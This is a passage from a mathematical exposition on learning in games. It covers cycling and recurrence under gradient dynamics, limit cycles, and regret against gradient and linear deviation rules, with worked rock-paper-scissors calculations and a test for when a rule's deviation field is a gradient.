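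Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, play approaches the smallest face of the strategy set that contains all the equilibria. For example, if rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that loses to the other three, players eventually stop using it and cycle among the rest. Play settles at a point only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is in pure actions. The recurrence theorem extends to networks of players who meet in pairwise zero-sum games, provided there is an interior equilibrium.

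The previous section mentioned recurrence in harmonic games under exponential weights. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to the whole family of penalties and to a wider class of harmonic games, with any number of players. A game belongs to the wider class if its actions can be given positive weights such that, at every combination of actions, the players' gains from switching to each action, multiplied by that action's weight, sum to zero. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium qualifies, with the equilibrium probabilities as weights. The number-naming game is therefore harmonic in this sense, although its unweighted gains do not sum to zero.

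Random noise in the learning process prevents recurrence. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that, in any harmonic game, noise makes the expected energy grow without limit, and play drifts towards the boundary even if the noise is very small. Finite steps have a similar effect in zero-sum games.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" has two meanings here. In vector calculus, a conservative field is a gradient field, and the game field of rock-paper-scissors is not one. Legacci and colleagues, in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, call games such as this one conservative because the learning dynamics have a constant of motion, which here is the conserved energy.

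Physicists use both meanings of "conservative", and a mass on a spring illustrates both. The spring's force is the gradient of a function of position, which makes it conservative in the vector calculus sense, so the total energy stays constant. Plotting the motion with position on one axis and momentum on the other gives a second vector field, whose arrows circle the origin.

The game field corresponds to the whirlpool. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) matches player 1's strategy in matching pennies with the position of the mass and player 2's strategy with its momentum. Half the squared distance to equilibrium then corresponds to the energy. Rock-paper-scissors has the same form, since its equation d²z₁/dt² = −3z₁ describes a spring of stiffness 3.

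For larger games, we can treat player 1's strategy added up over time as the position q, and player 1's accumulated payoffs as the momentum p. The motion then obeys Hamilton's equations, in which position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q, where H is the energy.

Play can conserve an energy without cycling. Bailey and Piliouras prove that two players who always receive the same payoff follow Hamiltonian dynamics, as players in a zero-sum game do. The energy is a difference of two convex functions when the players share a payoff and a sum of two in a zero-sum game. With the shared payoff xy, the motion (y, x) conserves x² − y², whose level curves are hyperbolas that run off to infinity. This field is also the gradient of xy, so it is conservative in both senses. With payoffs xy and −xy, the motion conserves x² + y², whose level curves are circles. To establish cycling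 in the plane, one therefore needs a conserved quantity with closed level curves and no resting point on the curve that play follows.

Letcher and colleagues define a Hamiltonian game more narrowly, as one in which the symmetric part of the Jacobian is zero. Their definition includes the game with payoffs xy and −xy but excludes the game with a shared payoff.

### Cycles that attract

On a conserved energy's level curves, each starting point has its own cycle, and a small push moves play to a neighbouring one for good. A limit cycle is different because it draws in nearby paths. Curved payoffs can produce one. Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, with

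u₁ = xy + x²/2 − x⁴/4 − x²y²/2

u₂ = −xy + y²/2 − y⁴/4 − x²y²/2

Play then moves clockwise around the origin, while its distance r from the origin changes at the rate r(1 − r²). From any starting point except the origin, play approaches the circle of radius 1.

Gradient learners in a finite game cannot have an attracting limit cycle away from the edges of the strategy space. Their motion there preserves volume, but an attracting cycle would squeeze a whole region of starting points onto a curve.

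The best-known example of an attracting cycle comes from Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that a natural learning rule need not reach equilibrium. His game is like rock-paper-scissors, except that a draw is worse for both players than a loss. The losing player switches to the action that beats the opponent's. The opponent is now losing and does the same, so play cycles through the six combinations that are not draws.

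Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for whether a proposed sequence of this kind is stable, meaning that all runs from some open set of starting points follow the sequence forever and approach the same limit. The test covers best-response dynamics, in which each player moves towards the best reply to the opponents' past play, and the replicator dynamic, also known as continuous-time exponential weights. They prove that a sequence is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other.

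The test tracks the scores as the players move through a proposed sequence of action combinations. While the players stay at one combination, every score grows at a constant rate, so the time until the next switch is a linear function of the current scores. The scores at the switch are therefore a matrix times the scores at the start of the stay. Multiplying these matrices in order gives one matrix for a full lap of the sequence. If the sequence is stable, this matrix has a real eigenvalue that is above 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and players whose scores start at its eigenvector visit the combinations in the proposed order. Conversely, such an eigenvalue and eigenvector guarantee stability if every stay lasts a positive time. The computation takes polynomial time for a given sequence, but finding a stable sequence requires a separate search.

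Take rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, a loss worth 0 and a draw worth d. By symmetry, each stay on the six-step cycle is longer than the one before by the same factor λ, which solves

λ³ + (d − 1)λ² + dλ − 1 = 0

With d = −1, λ is about 2.55, and the eigenvalue for a whole lap is about 273. With d = 0, λ is about 1.47. At d = 1/2 the game is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with rescaled payoffs, λ is exactly 1, and the cycle is no longer stable. So the six-step cycle is stable whenever a draw is worth less than the average of a win and a loss.

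Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition that doesn't require eigenvalues. If no player can gain by leaving the cycle at any point, except by taking its next step, the cycle is stable and attracts all nearby play under the replicator dynamic. The example meets this condition when d is negative. For d between 0 and 1/2, the loser can gain by switching to a draw, so the condition fails, but the cycle is still stable by the eigenvalue test. Cycles of four steps, like the one in matching pennies, are never stable in their sense, because the relevant scores return to their starting values each time around and nearby runs stay on separate cycles.

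Neither result covers gradient learners. In the game with d = −1, two gradient learners who start with the same strategy converge to the centre. If their strategies differ at all, the gap grows like e^(1.5t) until one of them reaches an edge. Finding out what happens next requires following their motion along the edges.

### Convergence and chaos

As the spiral in the previous section showed, a field can have circulation and still lead play to a point. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors if we subtract (κ/2)‖x − c‖² from each player's payoff, where x is that player's strategy, c is the centre and κ is a small positive number. If both players start from the same strategy, the motion becomes dx/dt = Mx − κ(x − c), and the radius shrinks like e^(−κt). With κ = 0.1, it shrinks by about 30% on every lap. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020)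 applies the same idea to games with hidden information, such as card games. It adds a term to the payoffs that depends on the players' own strategies, which makes an otherwise constant energy fall.

Play can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies zero-sum games in which the players adjust parameters and a smooth function turns these into mixed strategies, a simplified model of two neural networks training against each other. When the underlying game has two actions per player and an interior equilibrium, play is typically periodic, and in larger games it can be recurrent. But a player can also stop where the smooth function is flat, because small changes in the parameters don't change the strategy there. For some games this happens from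 a set of starting points with positive volume.

The number of dimensions limits how complicated the motion can become. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, bounded motion in a plane approaches a fixed point, a cycle, or a loop of fixed points joined by paths. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that three or more dimensions make room for chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow until they change the whole course of play. Two gradient learners in a finite game have linear equations of motion away from the edges of the strategy space, however many actions they have, so chaos requires those edges, curved payoffs or a third player.

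Exponential weights can produce chaos with two players, since its equations are not linear. Bailey and Piliouras cite a 2002 paper by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer that found chaos in learning a simple two-person game. Flokas and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that, with finite steps, exponential weights can be chaotic even in two-by-two potential games.

No general test can cover all these cases. Ahunbay and Bichler cite a proof that the replicator dynamic in finite games can simulate any computer program. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every game and starting point, whether play will ever enter a given region of the strategy set.

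## Computing regret when the deviation field is a gradient

A player's regret against many rules depends only on where their strategy started and where it is now, even when nobody can predict where play will go. This is true whenever the deviation field is a gradient, because regret is then the line integral of a gradient field along the player's path, and such an integral depends only on the path's endpoints.

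### The identity

Suppose player i follows gradient dynamics and stays away from the edges of the strategy set. Let φ be a strategy transformation whose deviation field is the gradient of a function h, so that φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ = ∇h(xᵢ). The time-averaged regret over a run of length T is

Rᵢ(φ) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ⟨φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ, ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)⟩ dt

The player's velocity is the utility gradient minus the average of its entries. Subtracting that average leaves the inner product unchanged, because the entries of φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ sum to zero. The velocity can therefore replace the gradient:

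Rᵢ(φ) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ⟨φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ, dxᵢ/dt⟩ dt = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇h(xᵢ), dxᵢ/dt⟩ dt

By the chain rule, the last integrand is dh/dt, the rate at which h changes along the player's path, so

Rᵢ(φ) = [h(xᵢ(T)) − h(xᵢ(0))] / T

The sum telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate values cancel. The strategy set is bounded, so h has a largest and a smallest value on it, and the regret is at most their difference divided by T. The regret therefore goes to zero at the rate 1/T whether play converges, cycles or does neither.

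Only the average gain from φ has to vanish. At any moment the player may have a lot to gain from φ, and such moments can recur forever, provided that later losses cancel the gains.

For a linear rule x → Px, the deviation field is a gradient exactly when P − I passes the averaging test from the section on conservative fields. "Always play paper" passes because each row of its matrix P is constant, so subtracting the row averages turns P into zero. The upgrade rule fails, so its regret must be calculated differently.

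Some rules that react to the player's own action also have a deviation field that is a gradient. Under one such rule, a player who draws rock or scissors tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, and a player who draws paper keeps it. If r, s and p are the player's probabilities of rock, scissors and paper, the deviation vector is ((s − r)/2, (r − s)/2, 0), which is the gradient of −(r − s)²/4. The total regret, meaning T times the average, is the fall in (r − s)²/4 since the start. If the player starts at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), it can never exceed 1/64. The coin rule has a symmetric matrix, and *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* calls the largest regret against rules with symmetric matrices symmetric linear swap regret.

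The same calculation works for any smooth h, not only a quadratic one. If the rule shifts each strategy by a small multiple of the gradient, from xᵢ to xᵢ + δ∇h(xᵢ), the regret is δ[h(xᵢ(T)) − h(xᵢ(0))]/T. The shifted point must still be a strategy, so Ahunbay and Bichler require the field to point inwards at the edges of the strategy set.

Replacing the utility gradient with the velocity works only for gradient learners. Under exponential weights, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the average payoff. The total regret against always playing action a is then ln(xₐ(T)/xₐ(0)), which also depends only on the endpoints but uses a different function. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2026) generalises this to three families of learning rules. For each family it defines when a deviation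 field counts as a gradient, using ordinary distances for gradient descent, distances derived from the penalty function for mirror descent, and accumulated payoffs for follow-the-regularized-leader, the score-keeping learners of the previous section. Under mild regularity conditions, total regret against such a field grows more slowly than T. The deviation rules against which average regret goes to zero can therefore differ between learners.

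### Regret against a fixed strategy

Let a be a fixed strategy and take h(x) = −½‖x − a‖². Its gradient is a − x, which is the deviation field of "always play a". The identity becomes

Rᵢ(a) = [‖xᵢ(0) − a‖² − ‖xᵢ(T) − a‖²] / (2T) ≤ ‖xᵢ(0) − a‖² / (2T)

A player has positive regret against an action a only if they end up closer to a than they started. Any two mixed strategies are at most √2 apart, so external regret is at most 1/T for any number of actions. A player who starts at the centre of the rock-paper-scissors triangle has external regret of at most 1/(3T).

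*Continuous Time Learning Algorithms in Optimization and Game Theory* (Sorin, 2022) proves the upper bound for any bounded stream of payoff vectors, whether or not it comes from a game, and for paths that run along the edges of the strategy set. The bound also holds if the player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, because the payoff then lies on or below its tangent, so switching to a gains the player at most ⟨a − xᵢ, ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)⟩.

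The prisoners' dilemma attains the bound. If both players start by cooperating with certainty, they shift together towards defection and reach it at time 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. Until then each player would have earned more by defecting outright, and these gains add up to exactly 1. Afterwards there is nothing more to gain, so the average regret over any longer run of length T is 1/T. The formula gives the same figure because the two corners are √2 apart.

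On the circular path in rock-paper-scissors, the players never stop moving. Starting from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), "always play rock" would gain the opponent's probability of scissors minus their probability of paper, which is

−(1/(2√3)) sin(√3 t)

at time t. Integrating from 0 to T gives a total of (cos(√3 T) − 1)/6. The identity gives the same answer without an integral. Since ‖x − rock‖² = ‖x‖² − 2r + 1 and the circle keeps ‖x‖² constant, the total regret is the change in the player's probability of rock.

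| Part of the lap completed | Probability of rock | Gain from rock at that moment | Total regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| one quarter | 1/3 | −0.289 | −1/6 |
| one half | 1/6 | 0 | −1/3 |
| three quarters | 1/3 | 0.289 | −1/6 |
| full lap | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The momentary gain swings between −0.289 and 0.289 on every lap. The total regret against "always play rock" never rises above zero, because play started where the probability of rock is highest. The probability of scissors starts at 1/4 and peaks at 1/2, so the total regret against "always play scissors" reaches 1/4 and then falls back. After ten laps, at T ≈ 36.3, the average regret against any fixed action is therefore below 0.007.

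In a two-player zero-sum game, these bounds locate the average of play. Add player 1's regret against a strategy a to player 2's regret against a strategy b. The payoffs the players actually earned cancel, leaving

u₁(a, x̄₂) − u₁(x̄₁, b) ≤ 2/T

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the players' average strategies over the run. Setting b = x̄₂ shows that player 1 could gain at most 2/T by leaving x̄₁ while player 2 plays x̄₂, and setting a = x̄₁ shows the same for player 2. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium even if the players circle it at a constant distance. Sorin proves that they converge to a single equilibrium, in zero-sum games and in a wider class. Sorin also shows that if play itself converges under a rule with vanishing external regret, its limit is an equilibrium.

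### One player's strategy or everyone's

So far h has been a function of player i's own strategy, and the derivation used only player i's velocity, so the other players may learn by a different rule, move at any speed or work against player i. Their behaviour changes player i's path, but the regret still depends only on the path's endpoints.

A function of the joint strategy is different. Its gradient has one block ∇ᵢh(x) for each player, and a small shift along it changes each player's strategy in a way that can depend on what the others are doing at that moment. Adding up each player's gain from their own shift, with the others' strategies held fixed, gives, per unit of shift,

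Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢh(x), ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)⟩

If every player's velocity equals their utility gradient, this sum is dh/dt, so its average goes to zero at the rate 1/T. The guarantee applies only to the sum, so one player's average gain can stay positive if another's stays negative.

Suppose player 1 chooses x and earns xy, while player 2 chooses y and earns −xy. Shifting along the gradient of h = xy moves player 1 to x + δy and player 2 to y + δx, so player 1 gains δy² and player 2 loses δx². If play goes round the unit circle, x² and y² both average 1/2, so on average player 1 gains δ/2 and player 2 loses δ/2, for a total of zero.

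If player 2 learns twice as fast, play starting from (1, 0) follows the ellipse x = cos(√2 t), y = −√2 sin(√2 t). The average of y² is now 1 while the average of x² is still 1/2, so the combined gain averages δ/2 instead of zero. Counting player 2's gain twice would make the average zero again, because the chain rule multiplies each player's term by that player's learning speed. Each player's regret against a fixed strategy still vanishes on the ellipse.

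Ahunbay's result on joint functions also requires all players to use equal step sizes. *Local (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on small deviations mentioned in the first section, gives the guarantee against gradients of arbitrary functions under this condition.

### When the game field is a gradient

The identity requires the deviation field to be a gradient but places no condition on the game. Alternatively, if the game field is the gradient of a potential V, regret vanishes against every rule, including those whose deviation fields are not gradients, such as the upgrade rule.

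The proof starts from the fact that V rises at a rate equal to the squared speed of joint play. Let B be the difference between the largest and smallest values of V. Then

∫₀ᵀ ‖dx/dt‖² dt = V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ B

The total squared speed stays below B however long the players keep learning, so their average speed must fall towards zero. Let D be any deviation field of player i whose vectors have length at most K. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two lengths, gives

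⟨D, dxᵢ/dt⟩ ≤ K ‖dxᵢ/dt‖

at each moment. Applied over time, the same inequality shows that the average speed is at most the square root of the average squared speed. Putting these together,

Rᵢ ≤ K · √((1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ‖dxᵢ/dt‖² dt) ≤ K √(B/T)

On a simplex, K is at most √2. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The shared payoff is the potential and B = 1, so each player's regret against any rule is at most √(2/T), or 0.1 at T = 200. The bound still holds at the edges of the strategy set, where the player drops the part of the gradient that points outwards. Since φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ never points outwards, including the dropped part can only lower the regret.

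The proof uses only the length of D, so D may change over time and depend on the other players' strategies. The bound therefore covers even a rule that switches to the best reply at every moment, which means that in a potential game the average gain from always playing the best reply also goes to zero. This gain cannot vanish on a cycle, because the opponent's strategy remains exploitable. On the rock-paper-scissors circle through (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for example, the best reply always gains at least 0.14.

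The rate 1/√T is a worst case. If the player's path has finite length L, the average speed is at most L/T and the regret is at most KL/T. In the prisoners' dilemma each player moves steadily towards defection and covers a distance of at most √2, so regret against any rule is at most 2/T. At T = 100 this bound is 0.02, while the general bound with B = 3 is about 0.24.

For rock-paper-scissors, the argument fails at its first step because no potential limits the total squared speed. On the circle through (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), each player's squared speed stays at 1/8, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives a bound that does not shrink as T grows.

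### The distribution that play leaves behind

Ahunbay connects these vanishing averages to a property of the time-averaged distribution of play. The time-averaged distribution is the distribution of the joint strategy at a time drawn uniformly at random between 0 and T.

If play continues for a further time s from the recorded strategy, the result is the strategy at a random time between s and T + s. This interval overlaps the original one from s to T, so the probability of any set of strategies changes by at most s/T, or one percentage point when T = 100 and s = 1. This bound goes to zero as T grows, so in the limit the motion leaves the distribution unchanged. Such a distribution is called invariant, or stationary. The players keep moving, but probability flows into each region as fast as it flows out.

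Invariance implies the zero averages. If the distribution does not change under the motion, then neither does the average of any function h over it. Away from the edges, the rate at which that average changes is

E[⟨∇h(x), F(x)⟩]

where F is the velocity field of joint play and E denotes the average over the distribution. This must therefore be zero for every smooth h. Conversely, if it is zero for every smooth h, the distribution is invariant. When all players move at the same speed, F is the game field, and the expression is the players' combined gain from a shift along ∇h. Having no regret against any gradient field then means the same thing as being invariant under gradient dynamics. In matching pennies, for example, play goes round a circle at constant speed, so the uniform distribution on the circle is invariant, although no point on it is an equilibrium.

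Invariance is a stronger condition than having no external regret. The three rounds of rock-paper-scissors in the first section, in which both players lean to rock, then paper, then scissors, give a distribution with one third of the probability on each of three points. Its regret against every fixed strategy is zero. But play starting from any of these points leaves it at once, so the distribution is not invariant, and some gradient field must detect this. One that does is the gradient of

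h = (r − s)(s − p)(p − r)

At each of the three points, h rises along play at the rate 1/32. For small enough δ, Player 1 would therefore have gained δ/32 in every round by shifting their strategy by δ∇h. On the continuous path around the circle, h rises and falls by equal amounts on each lap, so this regret vanishes.

In a potential game, invariance with h = V requires the average of ⟨∇V, F⟩ to be zero. This is the average squared speed, so the distribution must put all its probability on points where nobody moves. At those points, each player's velocity has zero inner product with any deviation vector, which is the same result that followed from Cauchy–Schwarz. In a finite run, squared speed can exceed ε for a total time of at most B/ε. In the matching game, where B = 1, the players' combined squared speed can therefore exceed 0.01 for at most 100 units of time, however long they play.

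## Computing regret against a linear strategy transformation on a cycle

If a deviation field is not a gradient, a player's regret depends on the whole path, not just its endpoints. On a cycle, the calculation is still short because every lap adds the same amount.

### Regret per lap

Suppose player i follows gradient dynamics, stays away from the edges of the strategy set and returns to the same strategy after a time τ, over and over. As in the previous section, the regret is the average of ⟨φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ, dxᵢ/dt⟩. The integral of this inner product over one lap is the circulation of the deviation field round the player's path, so

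average regret = (1/τ) ∮ ⟨φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ, dxᵢ⟩

An unfinished lap at the end of the run adds a bounded amount, which matters less as the run gets longer. The path here is the player's own path on their own triangle, not the path of joint play. If the player moves at η times the utility gradient, the circulation must also be divided by η. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* proves the same relation for a learner that takes finite steps, with η as the step size.

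Stokes' theorem turns the circulation into an area. Cut the region inside the path into small rectangles and add up the circulations round all of them. Neighbouring rectangles share a side and traverse it in opposite directions, so the shared sides cancel and only the outer path remains. The section on conservative fields gave the circulation round a small rectangle as its area times the difference between the two cross derivatives. This difference is the curl. For a linear rule x → Px, the deviation field (P − I)x has the same derivatives at every point, so the curl is a constant and

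average regret = curl × enclosed area / period

The area is positive if the player goes round anticlockwise and negative if the player goes clockwise. In a figure of eight, the areas of the two lobes have opposite signs and can cancel. The curl depends only on the rule, while the area and the period depend on the game and on where play starts.

### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

The upgrade rule from the first section, which replaces each action with the one that beats it, rotates the triangle by 120° about its centre. If two gradient learners start from the same strategy, they circle the centre in the direction of this rotation.

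Let the radius of the circle be ε. Turning the player's strategy by 120° moves it inwards by 3ε/2 and sideways, in the direction of play, by (√3/2)ε. The utility gradient has length √3ε and points exactly in the direction of play. The inward part is perpendicular to the gradient and earns nothing, and the sideways part earns

(√3/2)ε × √3ε = 3ε²/2

The regret has this value throughout the lap. It is 0.24 at ε = 0.4 and 0.25 on the largest circle that fits in the triangle, where ε² = 1/6. On the circle through (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where ε² = 1/24, it is 1/16, the same as the gain in each of the three rounds in the first section.

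The area formula gives the same result. At distance r from the centre, the tangential component of the deviation field has length (√3/2)r, so the circulation around a circle of radius r is √3πr² and the curl is √3. Multiplying the curl by the area πε² and dividing by the period 2π/√3 gives 3ε²/2.

The reverse rule replaces each action with the one it beats. It turns the triangle by 120° against the direction of play, so the regret against it is −3ε²/2 at every instant. If the player tosses a fair coin to choose between the two rules each time, the sideways parts of their deviation fields cancel. The combined field points straight at the centre and is the gradient of −(3/4)r². The regret against this mixture is zero throughout the lap, while regret against a fixed action, calculated in the previous section, averages zero over a lap.

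### Checking the answer with plain probabilities

The same numbers follow from counting how often each pair of actions comes up. At each instant the players draw their actions independently, but the probabilities they draw with move together. On the largest circle, the probability of rock is 1/3 + (1/3) cos(√3 t) for both players. The chance that both draw rock is the square of this, and its average over a lap is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. The probability of scissors runs a third of a lap out of step, so the chance that player 1 draws rock and player 2 scissors averages 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/12. By symmetry the whole table is:

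| Player 1 draws | Player 2 draws rock | Player 2 draws scissors | Player 2 draws paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| scissors | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| paper | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Half of all rounds are ties, compared with a third if both players always stayed at the centre. When player 1 draws rock, player 2 also has rock half the time, scissors a quarter of the time and paper a quarter of the time. Rock earns nothing on average in these rounds. Playing paper in them instead would beat rock in 1/6 of all rounds and lose to scissors in 1/12, so replacing rock with paper gains an average of 1/12 per round. Replacing scissors with rock gains another 1/12, as does replacing paper with scissors. The upgrade rule makes all three replacements and gains 1/4 per round.

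A fixed action gains nothing because each column of the table sums to 1/3, so the opponent is equally likely to play each action over the whole lap.

On a circle of radius ε, each tie has probability 1/9 + ε²/3 and every other pair of actions has probability 1/9 − ε²/6. Replacing one action with the action that beats it gains the difference between these two probabilities, ε²/2. Replacing it with the action it beats loses the same amount.

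This is enough to find the regret against every linear rule on three actions, because such a rule is just a list of six replacement probabilities and its gain is the sum of their separate gains. Write K for the imbalance of the rule:

K = [P(rock → paper) + P(paper → scissors) + P(scissors → rock)] − [P(rock → scissors) + P(scissors → paper) + P(paper → rock)]

The average regret is then ε²K/2, and the curl of the deviation field is K/√3.

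| Rule | K | Average regret at ε = 0.4 | Average regret on the largest circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace each action with the one that beats it | 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| replace rock with paper, keep the others | 1 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| toss a coin between the two other actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always play paper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| replace each action with the one it beats | −3 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

No linear rule has K above 3, so the linear swap regret on these circles is exactly 3ε²/2. Nonlinear rules can do better. The two players always have the same strategy, so a rule that replaces each strategy with the best reply to it would have gained about 0.48 per round on the largest circle.

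### Players who start from different strategies

As the section on cycles showed, players with different displacements z₁ and z₂ from the centre trace ellipses, with dz₁/dt = Mz₂ and dz₂/dt = Mz₁. The area inside an ellipse can have either sign. On the plane of the triangle, M turns a vector by 90° and stretches it by √3. The line from the centre to player 1 therefore sweeps out area at the rate (√3/2)⟨z₁, z₂⟩. The inner product ⟨z₁, z₂⟩ never changes during play, because M is antisymmetric. Multiplying the rate by the curl K/√3 gives

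average regret = (K/2)⟨z₁, z₂⟩

If both players start at the same point, ⟨z₁, z₂⟩ = ε² and the earlier formula applies. If they start at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre, they circle the other way. The upgrade rule would then have lost 3ε²/2 per round, and the reverse rule would have gained the same amount. If player 2 starts at the centre, or in a direction perpendicular to player 1's, both ellipses flatten into line segments. The average regret against every linear rule is then zero, although both players keep moving.

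Lasting regret therefore requires both a deviation field with nonzero curl and a path of the player's own that encloses some area. In rock-paper-scissors, the path encloses area from almost every pair of starting points, and then either the upgrade rule or the reverse rule has positive regret.

### A test for any number of actions

With more than three actions, the imbalance can be computed for each set of three. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that the deviation field of a linear rule is a gradient exactly when, for every three actions a, b and c,

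P(a → b) + P(b → c) + P(c → a) = P(a → c) + P(c → b) + P(b → a)

The probabilities of moving around the triple must add up to the same total in both directions.

A gradient field passes the test because P needs to be symmetric only after removing the directions a player cannot take, so P is a symmetric matrix plus a matrix whose columns all equal the same vector q. The second matrix adds the constant vector q to Px, because the player's probabilities sum to 1, and a constant field is the gradient of a linear function. The symmetric matrix adds the same amount to both sides of the test. The second matrix adds q(a) + q(b) + q(c) to both sides, because each action is the destination of one move in each direction.

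For the converse, fix a reference action a\* and define q(b) = P(a\* → b) − P(b → a\*) for each action b. If every triple containing a\* passes the test, subtracting q(b) from every entry in row b of P leaves a symmetric matrix. It is therefore enough to check those triples, which are 3 of the 4 triples for a player with four actions and 36 of the 120 for a player with ten.

Swapping two actions passes the test, since each direction round any triple that contains both has one move of probability 1. Replacing rock with an even mixture of the other two actions also passes. Every constant rule passes, because both sides add the probabilities of the same three destinations. Replacing one action with one other action fails if the player has at least three actions, because one side of the test is 1 and the other is 0.

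A linear rule on three actions has six free numbers and passes the test only if they satisfy one equation, so a rule drawn at random fails with probability 1.

### Building a cycle for any rule that fails

A failed test means that the deviation field has nonzero circulation around some loop in the player's strategy set, but it does not by itself show that any player would travel around that loop.

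Suppose an opponent can choose the payoffs freely from moment to moment, the circulation round a loop of length L is C > 0, and the player's utility gradient can have any length up to G. The opponent sets the gradient equal to the velocity that carries the learner round the loop at speed G. Each lap adds regret C and takes time L/G, so the average regret is CG/L. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* proves that small finite steps give at least a quarter of this rate, for any continuous deviation field. By contrast, *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* proves that gradient descent's total regret against a symmetric linear rule is at most of order √T after T rounds, for any sequence of bounded payoffs.

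Such an opponent is not itself learning, and its payoffs need not come from any fixed game. For each linear rule of player i that fails the test, Ahunbay and Bichler instead construct a fixed game in which all players follow gradient dynamics, their play cycles, and player i has positive regret against that rule. They assume that at least two players have three or more actions.

The construction puts rock-paper-scissors inside a larger game, using three actions of player i on which the rule fails and any three actions of another player j. When both players use their chosen actions, they receive the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors. All other payoffs are 0, including every payoff to the remaining players. Players i and j start from the same displacement ε from the even mixture of their three actions and circle as before. The three chosen actions earn 0 on average, the same as each player's other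 actions, so the gradient leaves the probabilities of the other actions unchanged. The rule may send some probability to actions outside the triple, but this doesn't affect the regret, because each of the three actions earns 0 on average in the rounds in which player i draws it. The regret is therefore ε²K/2, where K is the imbalance of the rule on the chosen triple.

The published proof of this formula contains two sign errors that cancel. Call the three actions rock, scissors and paper, in the order used here. In the proof, both players start with equal weights on rock and paper and a smaller weight on scissors. Paper earns more than rock against such an opponent, so both players must shift from rock to paper, but the printed solution has them shift from paper to rock. In the proof's coordinates, the angle of the path should be −√3 t but is printed as √3 t. The last line then gives the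 trace of a product of two matrices as K, but the trace is −K. With both corrections the regret is still ε²K/2.

If the imbalance K is negative, Ahunbay and Bichler reverse the sign of all payoffs, which makes the players circle the other way. An alternative keeps the payoffs unchanged and starts the two players on opposite sides of the even mixture. By the formula for different starting points, the regret is then −ε²K/2, which is positive.

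Ahunbay and colleagues conclude that projected gradient ascent is guaranteed to have no lasting regret against a linear rule if and only if the rule passes the test.

### How special the game has to be

Ahunbay and Bichler show that at least one game produces lasting regret, and rock-paper-scissors has a feature that many other games lack. Applying the area formula to paths that never close shows this feature. For a linear rule on three actions, the long-run average regret is the curl times the average rate at which the line from a fixed point to the player's strategy sweeps out area.

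In the number-naming game from the section on cycles, player 1's strategy oscillates in two perpendicular directions, with angular speeds 2 + 1/√3 and 2 − 1/√3. Suppose the orbit starts anticlockwise. The faster oscillation pulls ahead of the slower one, so the orbit flattens into a line, reopens clockwise, and then turns back. The full sequence takes about 5.4 units of time. In the long run the clockwise and anticlockwise areas cancel, and the total regret against any linear rule stays bounded. The average regret therefore goes to zero, even though play circulates forever and the rule may fail the test.

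When two gradient learners in a zero-sum game stay away from the edges of their strategy sets, a player can therefore have lasting regret against a linear rule only if that player's strategy oscillates in two directions at the same speed. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the speeds almost surely differ.

With three actions, symmetry between the players makes the two speeds equal. A zero-sum game that treats both players alike has an antisymmetric payoff matrix, which acts on the plane of the triangle as a quarter turn combined with a uniform stretch. For example, suppose a win with rock is worth 2 to either player and the other wins are worth 1. The centre of the circles moves away from the even mixture and the period shortens, but players who start together still move in circles. Their average regret against the upgrade rule is 2ε², compared with 3ε²/2 in the ordinary game.

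In two-player games, the requirement that two players have three or more actions cannot be relaxed. If player 1's only opponent has two actions, the opponent's strategy moves along a line, and so does player 1's utility gradient. The gradient must average to zero over a cycle, so its line passes through zero and the gradient always points one way or the other along a single direction. Player 1's strategy therefore moves back and forth on a line segment and encloses no area.

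With three players, a weaker condition is enough. Player 1 can have three actions and play two separate zero-sum games at the same time, each against an opponent with two actions. One opponent drives player 1's motion along one direction of the triangle, and the other drives it along the perpendicular direction. If the stakes make the two oscillations equally fast and the starting points put them a quarter of a cycle out of phase, player 1 moves in a circle and has lasting regret against the upgrade rule or its reverse.

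### Why two actions are too few

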